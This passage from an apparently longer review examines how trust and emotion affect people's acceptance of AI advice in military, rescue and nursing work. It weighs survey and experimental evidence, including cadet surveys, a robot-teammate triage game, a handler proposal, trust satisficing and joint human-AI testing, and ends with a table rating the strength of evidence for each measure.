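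About 80 percent of cadets called AI exciting, compared with 62 percent of the public. Cadets were also about twice as likely to worry about dangerous consequences, but less likely to call AI sinister. They still made fewer errors than the public, so people evidently don't need to feel neutral about a machine to use it carefully.

None of this proves that training caused the difference, despite Defense One's headline. West Point chooses its students, and it may choose people who would have done well anyway. Suppose that careful people accept mistaken advice 10 percent of the time and careless people 40 percent, and that no course changes either figure. If 90 percent of cadets are careful and 45 percent of the public are, the error rates will be

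$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.13 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.265$$

The cadets were less than half as likely to err as the public, but training did not cause the difference. The cadets also answered later than the public, who took part in the earlier survey. By the time the cadets answered, in May 2025, chatbots had become part of student life. Restricting the comparison to young people removes differences in age but not in nationality, schooling or motivation.

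A fairer test would randomly assign cadets to take the course this term or next, then test everyone between the two terms. If the course cut the error rate from 20 percent to 10, about 200 cadets in each group would be enough to detect the difference most of the time. Even then, the result might not transfer to a lieutenant with six seconds to decide, because the cadets were answering a survey. It might not transfer to the rest of the military either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole, though he thought it showed a path forward.

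Training individuals may also miss part of the problem. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study of flight crews who received automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding. If each of two pilots has a 60 percent chance of spotting a wrong cue, and both check independently and speak up, the crew will catch it 84 percent of the time. If one pilot leaves the checking to the other, the figure drops to 60 percent. A course could have crew members state their own view aloud before anyone looks at the automated cue.

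People must also feel able to disagree with AI advice. A survey of emergency nurses, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, found that those who felt safer using, questioning and reporting concerns about such advice had a much more favourable attitude to AI in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Perhaps a tool is less threatening when nurses feel free to object to it. But the survey relied on nurses' own reports at a single point in time, and nurses who view the tool favourably may not be more likely to challenge it.

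### What people believe about a robot teammate

An experiment on how to introduce a robot to its team also used triage. In Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026), the psychologist Hansol Rheem describes a video game set after a disaster with many casualties. Players examined victims' vital signs and decided whom to treat first, while a robot gave them subtle hints. One group believed that a person was operating the robot remotely, another that it was an autonomous AI system working with them, and a third that they were competing against it.

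Players who thought a person was controlling the robot learned the most, although Rheem had expected the largest gains among those with an autonomous robot. They gave the robot credit for their successes and found its intentions clearer, while players with an autonomous collaborator were more likely to blame it for failures. Rheem's explanation, which resembles the perfect automation schema, is that a hint disappoints people who expect a flawless machine, and that in this case they learned less as a result.

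Another explanation is that a hint makes more sense from a person, who might be holding back the answer to teach you something, than from a computer, which either has the answer or doesn't. Players in the first group were also told that the robot had a human operator but not that it was their collaborator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the operator from the effect of the role. Emotional connection alone doesn't seem to explain the learning, because the first group learned more than the collaborators even though both groups felt more connected to the robot than the competitors did.

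Rescue services can't use the winning version as it stands, because it would mean lying to their staff about who controls the robot. They could instead lower expectations honestly, by telling trainees that the robot only gives hints and is sometimes wrong. It's unclear whether that would work as well, or whether any of this applies to experienced paramedics, who have less to learn from a hint.

### Operators as handlers

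For autonomous systems whose workings soldiers can't inspect, Wood proposes making the operator's job more like a military dog handler's. The handler can't see into the dog's mind either, but she trusts the dog because she has worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave, and she decides when to take off the leash.

The handler would start working with the system before it was finished. She would see its training data and the mistakes it made, and would try to trick it into making more. In the field she would be responsible for what it did and could refuse to use it, even against orders. Afterwards she would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

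The attempt to trick the system is the most valuable part because failures are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a program fails once in 100 ordinary uses but once in five at dusk. A handler who watches 50 ordinary uses has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures. If she runs those 50 trials at dusk instead, she will see about ten. Her later unease when the light fades would be an integral emotion based on good evidence. Wood wants handlers to use such gut feelings as a quick check when there is no time for anything else.

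The role might also remove a motive for relying on the machine. If a handler expects to be held as responsible for the machine's mistakes as for her own, following it does not reduce her responsibility, so she has no reason to follow a machine that is wrong more often than she is. But this depends on whether she feels responsible as well as on whether the regulations make her so.

Wood points out that dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software makes them because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, and that one faulty program may control many aircraft at once. It seems at least as serious for his proposal that an update can change a program's habits overnight, whereas a dog's habits change slowly. A handler's instincts about the old version could then be worse than having none. Involving the handler in the retraining would help, if the army can make her available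 for every update.

Wood accepts that people grow attached to a machine when they work closely with it for months. He suggests pairing the handler with a program that technicians can load into different vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner. This could make the handler more willing to send a robot to a bomb, but it might also make her reluctant to let anyone replace the program with a better one.

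This is a philosophical proposal, and Wood reports no trial of it. A trial would be easy to design. Some operators would help train a system, and others would receive the finished system with a written list of its known faults. If the first group were no better at overriding the system when it was wrong, the list would be a much cheaper solution.

### Enough trust for the task

Much of the research on robots that fail is about how to repair trust, for instance with an apology. Webb and Hunt argue that this is too narrow, because the trust a team needs changes during a mission even when nothing goes wrong. They propose "satisficing", or aiming for a level of trust that is good enough for the current task.

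The courtyard benchmark shows why repairing trust can't always be the answer. The drone operator's program is right 90 percent of the time, whether she uses it to point a camera or to label targets near a crowded street. When she is pointing a camera, a wrong choice does about as much harm as a missed one, so the program only needs to be right more than half the time. Near the street, where a wrong label could lead to a strike, it may have to be right 95 percent of the time. An operator who correctly judges the program's accuracy there won't trust it enough to rely on it, and an apology or explanation that persuaded her to do so would make her overconfident. The remedy is to demand less of the program by having a person make the decision.

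In Webb and Hunt's framework, the team would agree before a mission on when control passes from robot to human. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close supervision. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, how closely they watch it and how far from it they stand. If people trusted the robot too little for the task, it might explain itself or hand over control. If they trusted it more than its abilities justified, it would warn them about its limits.

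The estimate of trust is the weak point. In the experiment with two rovers, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the rover they used most. With 22 participants, a correlation must exceed about .42 to be significant, and one of that size would still leave more than 80 percent of the differences in trust unexplained. People may also keep their distance from a robot because rubble is in the way, and a robot that stayed close but failed to respond made people more frustrated. The experiment suggests a possible measure of trust, but it did not test whether managing trust makes a mission more successful, so satisficing also remains a proposal.

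It also raises the question of what a robot should do when people distrust it for good reason. If its software treats low trust as a fault to correct, the robot will try to regain their trust, whereas checking its recent performance first might show that they are right. Webb and Hunt include ways to lower trust as well as raise it, but the approach depends on a reliable measure of performance, and a team that had one could simply show it to the operator.

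Webb and Hunt are warier than Wood of comparing robots to dogs. They warn that a rescuer who pictures a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, has misunderstood the simple loop of observing and acting that drives it. Wood wants the analogy to encourage a handler's vigilance, not a belief in the robot's loyalty. It is an open question whether people can adopt that vigilance without also imagining the robot as loyal.

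### Testing the person and the machine together

An experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) gives reason to doubt the assumption behind all these measures, that a good machine and a good operator make a good team. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who turned out to need emergency attention and low for the rest. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's percentage estimate of the risk, with its notes on the patient's data, or with both.

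Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the AI than without it when its estimates were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference. The notes alone had an effect similar to that of the estimates, but weaker.

Misleading estimates from the AI led participants to misjudge cases they would have got right alone. Separate tests of the AI and the nurses would have looked reassuring, because they had different weaknesses and could in principle have covered for each other. The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. Suppose a nurse and an AI system are each right in eight cases out of ten and fail in different ones. Together they could get all ten right, but if the nurse always follows the AI, they get only eight, and she would have got the other two right alone.

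An average can hide this. Suppose the AI is badly misleading in one case out of five and very accurate in the rest, with effects at the midpoints of the two ranges, a loss of 108 percent and a gain of 60 percent. Average performance still rises by about 26 percent (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 108). A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system, even though it made the nurses' judgement far worse for one patient in five. These figures come from the AI's best and worst cases, so a real mixture would be less extreme, but the average would still hide the harm.

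Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the thinking to the AI. Instead, the AI seems to have changed how they saw the patient. There is also no reason to think they feared or liked the AI, since they were reading old records. As with the text-only robot in Holbrook's drone task, bad advice did harm even without a friendly manner.

Nearly all the study's participants were students, and a dozen nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. Morey and colleagues say other studies have found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably does. They also developed the method they recommend, called Joint Activity Testing, and are building software for it, but their main recommendation doesn't depend on the method. They say testers should test people and the machine together, include cases where the machine performs well,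 moderately and poorly, and report the results for each kind of case separately.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a comparison of usual care with CONCERN, an early-warning system intended to combine AI with nurses' expertise. With CONCERN, patients' risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower and their average stay was more than half a day shorter. These outcomes for actual patients matter more than ratings of old cases, but they are averages and don't show what happens when the system misses a patient. A system that does well in real wards can still need to be tested for that.

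Such trials are rare for newer systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together live, and none examined who is accountable for an error or how a patient gets redress.

Joint testing could also settle much of the argument over emotional design. Researchers would give some operators a warm machine and others a plain one, make the advice wrong in a known share of cases, and count how often each group accepts good and bad advice. Suppose the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and warmth raises acceptance of good advice from 70 to 80 percent and of bad advice from 40 to 60 percent. Operators with the warm machine would accept good advice 90 more times and bad advice 20 more times. Warmth is then worth having if accepting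 bad advice does less than 4.5 times as much harm as accepting good advice does good. That is probably the case for a machine that reminds a medic to check a pulse. For the drone operator, who counts a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the same warmth would do more harm than good.

| Measure | Emotional process it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional behaviour in machines | Attachment, and feeling supported or let down | Weak: small experiments, with little on whether people also accept more bad advice |
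| Display that directs a pilot's attention | Unease or comfort that changes how often the pilot looks | Promising: better performance in live manoeuvres (Smith and Schnell), but higher trust may not mean better calibration |
| Confidence scores with quick feedback | Disappointment after bad advice | Moderate for the effect of accuracy on trust (Scielzo and Lin, 28 people); no comparison of displays |
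| Explanations of targeting advice | Reluctance to strike on a machine's word | Large experiments show less aversion (*Black Box Warfare*); less aversion is not always better |
| Explanations that adapt to stress | Stress and negative emotion | None yet: a concept (Fernando and colleagues) |
| Education about AI | Excitement and worry about AI | Suggestive: cadets erred less than the public (*What is Human in Judgment?*), but selection could explain it |
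| Lower expectations of a robot teammate | Disappointment and blame | Weak and indirect: one experiment changed the robot's supposed operator and its role together (Kennesaw State University) |
| Operators as handlers | Gut feeling, attachment and relief from responsibility | None yet: a proposal (Wood) |
| Trust satisficing | Frustration, and trust that is too low or too high for the task | None yet: a proposal, with a related 22-person experiment (Webb and Hunt) |
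| Joint testing, including wrong advice | Any feeling that changes which advice people accept | Strong evidence that separate tests can miss serious harm (Morey and colleagues); emotion not yet part of the tests |
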